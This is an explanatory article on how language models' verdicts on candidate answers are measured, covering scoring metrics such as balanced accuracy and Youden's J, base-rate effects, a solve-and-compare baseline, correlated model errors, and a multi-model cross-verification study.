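# Asking language models only for a verdict: how the judging of answers is scored and how it relates to solving

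## What it means to ask a model only for a verdict

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. People mostly use one to get answers, such as a number, a fact or a piece of code. It can also judge whether an existing answer is correct. Researchers rely on these judgements to filter models' output, train new models and check work that people cannot easily check themselves. Since 2021 they have also measured how well models judge answers, and whether a model that answers well also judges well.

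A model asked "What is 7 + 8?" has to produce a number, while a model asked "7 + 8 = 15, true or false?" is given the number and only has to say whether it is correct. The same model's two replies can disagree. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, reported that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 to the first question and "False" to the second.

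A *solver* is a model that has to produce an answer, and a *verifier* is a model that has to judge one. The answer the verifier judges is the *candidate*, and its output, correct or incorrect, is the *verdict*. The *reference answer*, here 15, is known to be right. Experimenters use it to score the verdict and normally hide it from the verifier.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the same definitions in symbols. A solver maps a problem x to a solution y, and a verifier maps the pair (x, y) to 1 or 0. Many problems have more than one correct solution, so the right verdict is 1 if y is any of them and 0 otherwise. The solver and the verifier may both write out their reasoning first, but only the verifier's final 1 or 0 is the verdict.

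A test of verifiers needs wrong candidates as well as right ones, because otherwise a model that always replied "correct" would get full marks. Li and colleagues had the solver write one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, such as 80167 and 98815 for 89541 − 9374. The same model then judged the answers in a separate query. On arithmetic like this, GPT-4's verdict matched whether the answer was meant to be correct 75.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure measures consistency rather than correctness, because a model that gets a sum wrong and then approves its own mistake still counts as consistent.

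### Neighbouring tasks

Several other tasks also put an answer in front of a model, and papers often discuss them under the same name.

| Task | What the model sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | "What is 7 + 8?" | A number |
| Giving a verdict | The question and the candidate 16 | Correct or incorrect |
| Choosing the better answer | The question and two candidates, 15 and 16 | One of the two |
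| Scoring quality | The question and the candidate 16 | A grade, for instance from 1 to 10 |
| Writing a critique | The question and the candidate 16 | A description of what is wrong |
| Finding the first wrong step | The question and a solution in several steps | The position of the first error |
| Matching a reference | The question, the candidate 16 and the reference answer 15 | Match or no match |

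Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VerifyBench* that reward models, which score answers during training, are usually tested on choosing the better of two answers. This requires only a ranking, whereas a verifier has to reject both answers if both are wrong. A quality score becomes a verdict only once someone sets a pass mark. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these formats, including correct/incorrect labels, scores from 1 to 10 and knock-out tournaments between answers, and found that they overlapped only in part. A result for one format is therefore weak evidence about another.

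A critique requires more than a verdict, since a model can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 criticise proposed colourings of a graph, a network of points in which connected points must have different colours. The critiques cited connections that did not exist and often missed connected points that shared a colour. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a judge of computer programs must submit a verdict, a written diagnosis, and a small program that prints an input on which the candidate should fail. An outside program can test that input, which helps distinguish finding the bug from guessing "wrong" and being lucky.

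Matching a reference is the easiest task to mistake for judging, because the output is the same single word. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, gives a small Llama model the question, the true answer and the predicted answer, and the model replies YES or NO. It has to recognise whether the two answers mean the same thing, but it does not have to be able to answer the question itself. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of candidates correctly with the reference but only 78.9% without it.

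The candidate may be a bare final answer, such as "616", or a full worked solution that ends in 616. With a bare answer, the verifier has to work out a number itself. A worked solution gives it steps to check, but then "correct" could refer to the final answer or to the reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, labelled a worked solution correct whenever it reached the right final answer, and they noted that some solutions do so through flawed reasoning. Under that rule, a verifier that rejects such a solution because of the flaw is marked wrong. A mathematical proof has no final number to check, so a verdict on a proof has to cover the argument.

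### Why people expected judging to be easier

The expectation that judging an answer is easier than producing one comes partly from the theory of computation. Factoring 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts, ending at 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. Complexity theorists call the problems a computer can solve quickly P, and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly NP. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared their expectation that recognizing a wrong answer is easier than writing a good one to the hypothesis that NP is larger than P.

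The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gave the current popular form of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A Sudoku takes many trials to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. A team of engineers may need years to build a large website, but any user can quickly see whether it works.

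Another reason that judging can be easier than solving comes from psychology. People recognise a name on a list more easily than they remember it unaided, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, apply this to language models with the questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?". A model giving a verdict chooses between two outputs, whereas a model writing an answer chooses each piece from its whole vocabulary and can go wrong at any piece. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) adds that when a question has many right answers, the solver has to divide its probability among them, while the verifier can judge each one separately. The difficulty of judging also depends heavily on the candidate answer. Davidson and colleagues observe that "Banana" is far easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

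None of this helps when a problem has no short check. People ordinarily check whether 7 + 8 is 15 by adding 7 and 8. Wei lists adding two 900-digit numbers as a task that often takes as much work to check as to do. He also lists tasks that take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that anyone can propose in a sentence would take years to test. Saunders and colleagues use the example of hashes, short codes that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of data. Checking a hash means computing it again, so checking may be no easier than solving. By contrast, finding data that produces a given hash is hard, but checking a proposed piece of data is easy.

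Wei notes that preparation can make answers easier to check. Checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and checking a program is trivial with good test cases. A verifier in the strict sense has no answer key. If the problem also offers no shortcut, the verifier has to solve it first, and any errors in its solution carry over to its verdict.

Even when a short check exists, a model may not carry it out. Stechly and colleagues argued that computational complexity should matter little to a model that works by something like approximate retrieval of text it has seen. Their graph colourings are a good test, since the full check is one pass over the connections. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It accepted only 25 of 382 incorrect ones, but this is little evidence of checking, because it rejected nearly everything. In the Game of 24, where a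 player combines four numbers to make 24, they gave GPT-4 expressions that all equalled 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so in some cases it got the right result and still gave the wrong verdict.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found the same separation in a simpler setting. They gave four small models short word problems in which two single-digit numbers add up to a two-digit number. All four could compute every sum. The researchers then showed them worked solutions in which the same wrong number appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Each was paired with a correct solution. The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, judged only about 12% of the pairs correctly and tended to call the wrong solutions valid.

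The researchers traced this to components in the middle layers, which compared the two printed numbers before the correct sum became available in higher layers. When they copied the signal from the higher layers into an early layer, the model caught most of the errors. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so the result does not describe large current models. It does rule out the general claim that being able to solve a problem always means being able to judge an answer to it.

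### The first measurements

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained the verifiers that started much of this work. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They briefly trained a solver on the problems, used it to produce 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the solver produced 100 solutions, and the system returned the one to which the verifier assigned the highest probability.

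Using a verifier to choose among a model's solutions improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the gain partly to "verification being a simpler task than generation in general". Their own tests leave some doubt about this, because a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of quality instead of a thorough check. Results got worse beyond 400 solutions per problem, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rates highly.

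In 2022 researchers began to ask general models about their own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they showed a model a question with an answer it had proposed, and asked whether the answer was true or false. Without examples, the model typically gave a probability near 50%.

Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, compared answering, judging and critiquing directly. They trained five models of different ability to do all three. The main task was to summarise what a passage says on some topic, with human readers as the standard. Four artificial tasks had exact answers: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT), putting words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text (RACE).

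Answering, judging and critiquing produce different kinds of output, so the researchers measured all three by the quality of answers. For answering, they took the average quality of one answer from the model. For judging, they drew two answers to the same question, used the model's own judgement to pick one, and measured its quality. For critiquing, the model criticised both answers, and they picked the one with the less severe valid criticism. The gap between answering and judging is the quality for judging minus the quality for answering.

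That is not the difference between two accuracies. Suppose a solver gets a certain question right with probability p, and that the verifier, shown one right and one wrong answer, picks the right one with probability q. Picking from two independent answers then raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

The gain is positive whenever q exceeds one half. If a solver is right 90% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, with ties broken by a coin toss, accuracy rises from 90% to 95.4%, even though the verdicts are less accurate than the answers. Under the same formula, even a perfect verifier adds nothing if the solver never produces a right answer.

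Saunders and colleagues made this choice for two reasons. Stronger models make fewer and subtler errors, so raw verdict accuracy is hard to compare across models. The researchers also wanted to know whether a model can tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question, and a verifier can raise its raw accuracy just by identifying which questions are hard.

They found a positive gap between answering and judging except where a model could not do the task at all. By their measure, a positive gap means that the models judged better than chance, not that judging was easier than solving. Judging did better than critiquing on summaries and 3-SAT, but worse on addition and RACE. The researchers suspected that their method favoured critiques on the simple tasks, because an outside check discarded invalid critiques while nothing corrected the model's judgements. The following sections cover later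 experiments, which scored the verdicts themselves, mostly on much stronger models.

### What depends on verdicts

The most direct use of a verdict is to pick among a model's sampled answers. Stechly and colleagues tested how much a faultless check helps by letting GPT-4 guess up to 15 times until an ordinary computer program confirmed a solution. Its success rate rose from 16% to 40% on graph colouring and from 5% to 28% on the Game of 24. When GPT-4 judged and criticised its own attempts instead, those rates fell to 2% and 3%, though its success rate on a block-stacking task rose from 40% to 55%.

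Training depends on verdicts too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones, so something has to judge which are good. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Yan and colleagues had verifiers of different accuracy, all with access to reference answers, select solutions for training a model. The model trained on Qwen3-4B's selections did better on three mathematics tests than the one trained on selections by the less accurate Llama-3.1-8B. When a problem has no reference answer, a model's verdict may be the only reward available, and training then reinforces any mistakes in it.

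People also hope to use models' verdicts and critiques to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot evaluate alone, a problem called scalable oversight. Saunders and colleagues asked readers to find flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in summaries. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. How far this approach can go depends partly on whether checking work is easier than doing it. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* identifies the belief that checking is easier as its author's main disagreement with Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. Saunders and colleagues, who built their programme on assisted checking, also listed exceptions to that belief. For example, evaluating a plan for solving climate change may require answers to complex economic questions, which may in turn require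 predictions about the climate.

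## Scoring verdicts and comparing them with solving scores

A verifier can make a mistake by rejecting a correct candidate or by accepting an incorrect one. Suppose a test contains 60 correct and 40 incorrect candidates, and a verifier accepts 54 of the correct ones and 16 of the incorrect ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
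| Candidate is incorrect | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The usual scores all come from these counts.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | 54 / 60 | 90% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | 24 / 40 | 60% |
| Accuracy | (54 + 24) / 100 | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 75% |
| Balanced F1 | 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) | 72% |
| Precision | 54 / 70 | 77% |

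TPR is calculated over only the correct candidates, and TNR over only the incorrect ones. The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, here 10%, and the false positive rate is 1 − TNR, here 40%. Precision is calculated over only the accepted candidates, so it measures how far a user can trust an acceptance. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* subtracts the solver's accuracy from precision to get "verifier gain", which a later section uses.

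Balanced accuracy is 75% both for a verifier with rates of 90% and 60% and for one with rates of 75% and 75%. Balanced F1 is 72% for the first and 75% for the second, and it is zero for a verifier that accepts everything.

The names of these scores vary between papers. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of verifiers on difficult mathematics, notes that an earlier test, ProcessBench, calls balanced F1 the "F1 score". The ordinary F1 score combines TPR with precision instead. It would be 83% here, and it does not count the 24 correct rejections. *BioPRM* (2026), which tests models on the steps of biological protocols, treats an error as the "positive" case, so its "recall" is the share of errors caught, called TNR here.

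### How the mix of candidates changes the score

If 90 of the 100 candidates are correct, a verifier that accepts everything has 90% accuracy. Its TPR is 100% and its TNR is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The verifier in the example would have lower accuracy on the same test, even though it distinguishes correct candidates from incorrect ones.

| Correct candidates out of 100 | Accuracy | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict |
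|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| 60 | 78% | 77% | 75% | 60% |
| 10 | 63% | 20% | 75% | 90% |

The verifier's TPR and TNR are the same in every row. Only the base rate, the share of candidates that are correct, has changed.

Real tests are often this uneven. In *BioPRM*, a model that always answered "correct" would judge 88.53% of the steps correctly. *UQ* (2025) compared an automatic validator with human reviewers on answers to difficult questions. The two agreed on 92% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The validator accepted 12% of these answers and the reviewers accepted 4%, a single answer. A validator that rejected every answer would therefore have agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time. For the actual validator, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.468.

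Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge, because it does not depend on the base rate. Their argument starts from Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

J is zero for a verifier that ignores the candidate and 1 for a perfect one. The difference between the rates at which a verifier accepts two solvers' answers is J times the difference between the solvers' accuracies. If one solver is right 70% of the time and another 50%, the verifier in the example, with a J of 0.5, would accept 75% of the first solver's answers and 65% of the second's, reducing a 20-point difference to 10. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks verifiers in the same order as J.

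Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy gave the judge that best ranked a set of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for ordinary F1.

Ranking models is only one use of a verifier. In another of their examples, one judge has a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 97.5%, while a second has a TPR of 20% and never accepts a wrong answer. The first judge has slightly higher balanced accuracy. Someone who wanted to keep only correct answers, and didn't mind discarding many, would choose the second because its precision is 100%.

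Two verifiers can also have the same balanced accuracy but make different kinds of errors. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs that judge candidate solutions, and scored the programs by J on a scale up to 100. Kimi K3 scored 53.4, with a TPR of 70.2% and a TNR of 83.2%. GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9, with a TPR of 56.8% and a TNR of 96.0%. GPT-5.6-sol's programs accepted far fewer wrong solutions than Kimi K3's but rejected many more correct ones.

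Davidson and colleagues use a different correction, which subtracts the score of always guessing the commoner class. If α is the share of candidates that are incorrect, the corrected score is

(1 − α) × TPR + α × TNR − max(α, 1 − α).

The first two terms add up to ordinary accuracy. When 10% of candidates are incorrect, a verifier needs accuracy above 90% to get a positive score. The verifier in the example scores −3 points with that mix and +18 points when 40% are incorrect. Even a perfect verifier can score only 10 points when 10% are incorrect, compared with 50 on an even mix of correct and incorrect candidates, so corrected scores from different mixes are not directly comparable. On an even mix, the corrected score is balanced accuracy minus 50 points.

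None of these corrections allows for how subtle the wrong candidates are. Implausible ones raise the TNR whatever the base rate.

### Why verdict and solving scores are on different scales

Guessing scores 50% on a balanced verdict test and 1/k on a question with k options, or 25% with four. On an open question it scores almost nothing, such as 0.1% if the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. A verdict score of 76% and a solving score of 60% therefore do not show that a model judges better than it solves.

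A common adjustment rescales each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If g is the score for guessing, the adjusted score is

(score − g) / (1 − g).

After correction for chance, a balanced accuracy of 80%, a score of 70% on four-option questions and a score of about 60% on open questions all become roughly 0.6. The 76% above becomes 0.52, which is lower than the solving score. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports chance-corrected scores for how far models agree with their own earlier answers. The averages for its twelve kinds of test range from −0.11, slightly worse than chance, to 0.94.

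The adjustment works best if a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the rest will score 50% on average, which gives the same adjusted score as knowing the answer a third of the time and guessing blindly otherwise. Equal adjusted scores in the middle of the scale may also mean different things, because the questions differ.

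*RankAlign* (2025) calculates the correlation between two preferences over many possible answers, instead of comparing accuracies. For example, one preference is how strongly a model prefers to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", and the other is how strongly it prefers "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. This works even though the two prompts have very different numbers of possible outputs. Like the test by Li and colleagues, the correlation measures consistency rather than correctness.

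### What a verifier can score by solving the problem itself

A model can give verdicts without examining the candidate, by solving the problem itself and accepting only an answer that matches its own. The score it would get this way is the *solve-and-compare baseline*. This baseline can be calculated from p, the probability that the model solves the problem, and q, the probability that, when the model is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as the candidate.

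The model accepts a correct candidate only if its own answer is correct, which happens with probability p. It accepts an incorrect candidate only if it makes the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − p)q. Therefore

TPR = p

TNR = 1 − (1 − p)q

balanced accuracy = ½[1 + p − (1 − p)q].

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, TPR is 60%, TNR is 92% and balanced accuracy is 76%. A model that solves 60% of problems can score 76% on verdicts with no skill at checking. With q = 0.8, as when a model judges its own answers and tends to repeat its mistakes, TNR falls to 68% and balanced accuracy to 64%.

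Subtracting the solving accuracy p from this balanced accuracy leaves

½(1 − p)(1 − q),

which is never negative. A study that defines the generation-verification gap as balanced accuracy minus solving accuracy will therefore find a gap even in a model that only solves and compares, unless the model always solves the problem or always repeats the candidate's mistake. The gap can be large for a very weak model. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, balanced accuracy is 46%, worse than a coin toss, yet it is 36 points above the solving accuracy.

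A model that judges answers only by solving the problem and comparing results cannot exceed a balanced accuracy of (1 + p) / 2, even if it never repeats the candidate's mistake. Higher accuracy is therefore evidence that the model is doing something more. For example, Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 could give the final score of basketball games from around 2013 half the time, which puts this limit at 75%, but its balanced accuracy in judging proposed scores was 84%.

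#### The assumptions behind the baseline

The calculation assumes that each problem has one correct answer. If a Sudoku has ten solutions, a model that finds one would reject the other nine. If it were equally likely to find any of the ten, its TPR would be p / 10. A high TPR on such problems is therefore hard to explain by solving and comparing.

It also assumes that the model's attempt at a problem is independent of the candidate. But a verifier is given the candidate, so a persuasive wrong solution may lead it to the same wrong answer, and a good partial solution may help it solve a problem that it could not solve alone.

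Even if two models' successes are independent on each problem, they can be correlated across a whole test, because models tend to find the same problems hard. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.6. If an equally able solver supplies the candidates, three-quarters of the correct ones will come from the easier half. The baseline TPR is then 75%. With q = 0.2, TNR is 87.5% and balanced accuracy is 81%, compared with 76% if only the average is used. An accurate baseline therefore requires p for each problem, weighted by the candidates in the test.

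#### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured something close to q for pairs of different models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

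For a model that solves 60% of problems, these figures give the following baselines.

| Where q comes from | q | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.20 | 92% | 76% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 0.42 | 83% | 72% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 0.60 | 76% | 68% |
| Invented example, repeated mistakes | 0.80 | 68% | 64% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 0.87 | 65% | 63% |

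Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. As models improve, p and q may therefore both rise, with partly offsetting effects on the baseline. A model with p = 0.7 and q = 0.8 has a baseline of 73%, lower than the 76% for a weaker solver with q = 0.2.

Open questions probably give lower values, because there are more ways to be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran the same models repeatedly on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers. Some GPQA questions produced the same wrong answer in every set of runs, while wrong answers on AIME often varied. Part of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options, because shuffling them changed the models' answers.

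A model judging its own answers is the extreme case. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats in all 15 further attempts. On such a question, p is close to 0 and q is close to 1, so a model that judges by solving the question and comparing answers would reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent. More reasoning could therefore raise p while making the remaining errors harder for the same model to catch.

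*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that verifiers solve and compare. The researchers read the reasoning that models wrote before their verdicts and found that the models tended to work out their own solution first. They then had another model check for solving mistakes in cases where a verifier had rejected a correct candidate, and on hard problems it found them in 39.1% of those cases. This supports the baseline as a partial description of what verifiers do, but leaves most of the wrongful rejections unexplained.

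### Testing a published claim

*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning, with verifier accuracy often exceeding 70% even when solving accuracy is below 50%.

Their system, CARENLI, gives a medical text and a statement to a model, which must decide whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the text describes a leukaemia drug at about five times the standard daily dose and the statement predicts that the treatment will help, so the correct answer is "contradicts". The test has 80 items, 20 for each of four kinds of reasoning. One step of the system chooses the kind of reasoning, a solver answers, a verifier checks the answer, and a refiner corrects it if necessary. In a second version, the researchers supplied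 the kind of reasoning themselves.

The researchers scored verdicts by plain accuracy, counting a verdict as right if the verifier accepted a correct answer or flagged an incorrect one. The base rate of correct answers is the solver's own accuracy, so a verifier that accepted every answer would get the same score as the solver, and one that rejected every answer would get 100% minus that score.

The reported verifier accuracy equals the solver's initial accuracy in all 32 combinations of model, kind of reasoning and version of the system. The table below shows six of these combinations. "Combined factors" refers to items like the leukaemia example, where the answer depends on the drug, dose, schedule and patient together.

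| Model and kind of reasoning | Solver's initial accuracy | Verifier accuracy | Rejecting everything | Accuracy after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, combined factors | 49.1% | 49.1% | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, combined factors | 48.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o, combined factors | 19.7% | 19.7% | 80.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, combined factors | 15.6% | 15.6% | 84.4% | 14.0% |
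| GPT-4o, risk, kind supplied | 70.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, risk, kind supplied | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

A verifier that accepts everything would get these scores. They don't prove that this verifier did so, because the refiner acts on the verifier's objections, and the researchers report that it revised up to 39% of answers on one kind of reasoning. The paper may also have mistakenly printed the same figures for two different quantities. Either way, the scores are not evidence of skill at checking. With Davidson and colleagues' correction, the verifier never scores above zero, and GPT-4o scores −61 points on combined factors.

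The figures for CARENLI also do not show the claimed pattern. Accuracy after refinement is below 50% in eight of the 32 combinations, and verifier accuracy does not exceed 70% in any of those eight. GPT-4o on risk comes closest, with 35% accuracy after refinement and 70% verifier accuracy. This gap arises because the verifier judged the initial answers, 70% of which were correct, and refinement then halved that accuracy. Comparing the verifier with models that answered without CARENLI's instructions gives larger gaps, but the verifier did not judge those answers.

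Even if the pattern had been there, it would have needed a comparison with a judge that always gives the same verdict. When a solver is right only 25% of the time, a judge that rejects every answer is 75% accurate.

### Choices that move the score

Sometimes a verifier's output contains no readable verdict, for instance because its reasoning reaches the length limit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* discards such outputs. Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance and half a rejection. Yin and colleagues keep them in the total but give them no credit, so they count as wrong.

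Suppose a test has 50 correct and 50 incorrect candidates, and the verifier gives 40 readable verdicts in each group, 36 of them right. Its balanced accuracy is 90% if the unreadable outputs are dropped, 82% if each counts as half right and 72% if each counts as wrong. Dropping them is especially generous when the verifier runs out of space mainly on the hardest problems.

Tests also often contain several candidate answers for each problem. Zhou and colleagues took eight answers per problem from each of 15 solvers, so one verifier could judge up to 120 answers to the same problem. These verdicts are not independent, because a verifier that works out the wrong answer to a problem is likely to reject every correct candidate for it.

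With 100 problems, eight candidate answers each and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points if all 800 verdicts are independent. If the verdicts on each problem are either all correct or all incorrect, it is about 8.5 points. The actual margin is normally between these two values, and researchers can estimate it by resampling whole problems instead of single verdicts.

Yin and colleagues found strong clustering of this kind. In the records they analysed, between 87.9% and 96.0% of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every candidate for their task. A program applies the same mistaken rule every time, so clustering is probably weaker when a model judges each candidate afresh. Yin and colleagues average the results within each task before averaging across tasks, so a task with many candidates does not count for more. When *Hard2Verify* scores verdicts on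 single steps, it pools the steps from all solutions, which gives long solutions more weight.

A third difficulty, which Cobbe and colleagues noted, is that some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes solutions that ended in the correct answer despite missing steps, unjustified assumptions, misread symbols or miscalculations. If 10 of 50 "correct" candidates have a fatal flaw, a verifier that checks every argument perfectly will reject them, and its measured TPR will be 80%. A verifier that only compares final answers will accept all 50. Labels based on final answers therefore favour solving the problem and comparing answers over checking the argument.

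The frequency of such solutions depends on the problems and on what counts as a flaw. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 questions for which a baseline model's correct answers had all come from faulty reasoning. Of the solutions counted, 4 of GPT-5's 29 and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were false positives of this kind. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that had exposed this weakness in the baseline model.

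*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions with a correct final answer and an error in the reasoning. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. The others had errors in side remarks, in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, or in calculations that did not affect the conclusion. A strict rule that counts any error would label all 24 solutions incorrect, while a rule that counts only errors that undermine the argument would label two incorrect.

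### Two meanings of "verification accuracy"

Some papers use "verification accuracy" for a different quantity. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) define it as the probability of picking a correct answer from several samples. They call the generation-verification gap positive when this probability is higher than the accuracy of a single sample.

It is possible to choose one of several answers without judging any of them. Shafayat and colleagues do this by majority vote. If a solver is right 60% of the time and always gives the same answer when it is wrong, a majority vote among three independent samples is right 64.8% of the time. Their definition counts that figure as verification accuracy, even though no model has judged an answer.

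The share of problems for which the verifier picks a correct answer also depends on the solver. It cannot exceed Pass@K, the share for which at least one of the solver's K samples is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as Pass@K minus the verifier's share.

A large gap therefore reflects well on the verifier under one definition and badly under the other. Suppose a single sample is correct 60% of the time, Pass@K is 80%, and a verifier picks a correct answer for 65% of the problems. The gap is 5 points by Shafayat and colleagues' definition and 15 points by that of *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. With a perfect verifier, the first gap would grow to 20 points and the second would shrink to zero.

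## Fifteen models judging one another's answers

The accuracy of a verdict can depend on the problem, the solver that wrote the answer and the verifier that judges it. Zhou and colleagues varied all three by having 15 models solve the same problems and judge their own and one another's answers. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and in the main experiment none used the long hidden reasoning of later models.

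The problems covered three subjects. The 2,347 mathematics problems ranged from GSM8K's school exercises to the AIME competition. Another 1,196 were college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, mostly with ten options. The last 901, which the researchers call natural language reasoning, were mainly about what follows from a short text.

Each model wrote 64 answers to each problem, and its solving accuracy was the share that were correct. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by averaging this share over all 15 models. From each set of 64 answers they kept eight as candidates for judging, four correct and four incorrect where possible. If a weak solver had only two correct answers, they kept both and added six incorrect ones. Each verifier judged about 533,000 candidates. It received the problem and one worked solution, then wrote an explanation followed by a verdict. The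 researchers counted a candidate as correct based only on its final answer.

### Why verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems

Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in all three subjects, while TNR showed no clear trend. The verifiers were therefore more likely to reject correct answers on hard problems, but they were not consistently better at catching wrong answers on easy ones. If they had accepted more answers of both kinds on easy problems, TNR would have fallen as TPR rose.

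In one of the hardest problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? Bob chooses from six balls, two of them the same colour, and the contents match only if he picks one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. The models solved this problem 7.5% of the time on average. Qwen2.5-3B got it right, but GPT-4o rejected its solution. GPT-4o agreed that two of the six outcomes were favourable, but then gave the probability as 1/5.

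To find out how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations for 5,000 correct candidates at each level of difficulty. It checked whether GPT-4o had worked out any part of a solution itself and used the correct answer to check that work for mistakes. The 39.1% figure for hard problems in the previous section comes from this analysis. The share of wrongful rejections with such mistakes grew as problems became harder.

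The figure covers only one verifier, and the definition of a solution was so broad that any statement by GPT-4o about what was true in the problem could count as a partial solution. A mistake in an explanation also may not be the reason for the rejection. Checking whether mistakes were rarer in explanations that ended in a correct acceptance would give stronger evidence.

Some rejections depend on how the test defines a correct answer. In one question, the premises are that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The reference answer is "Uncertain", because nothing in the text rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B rejected a candidate that gave this answer because it used ordinary knowledge about animals, rather than the strict logic the test required, and judged the right answer to be "No".

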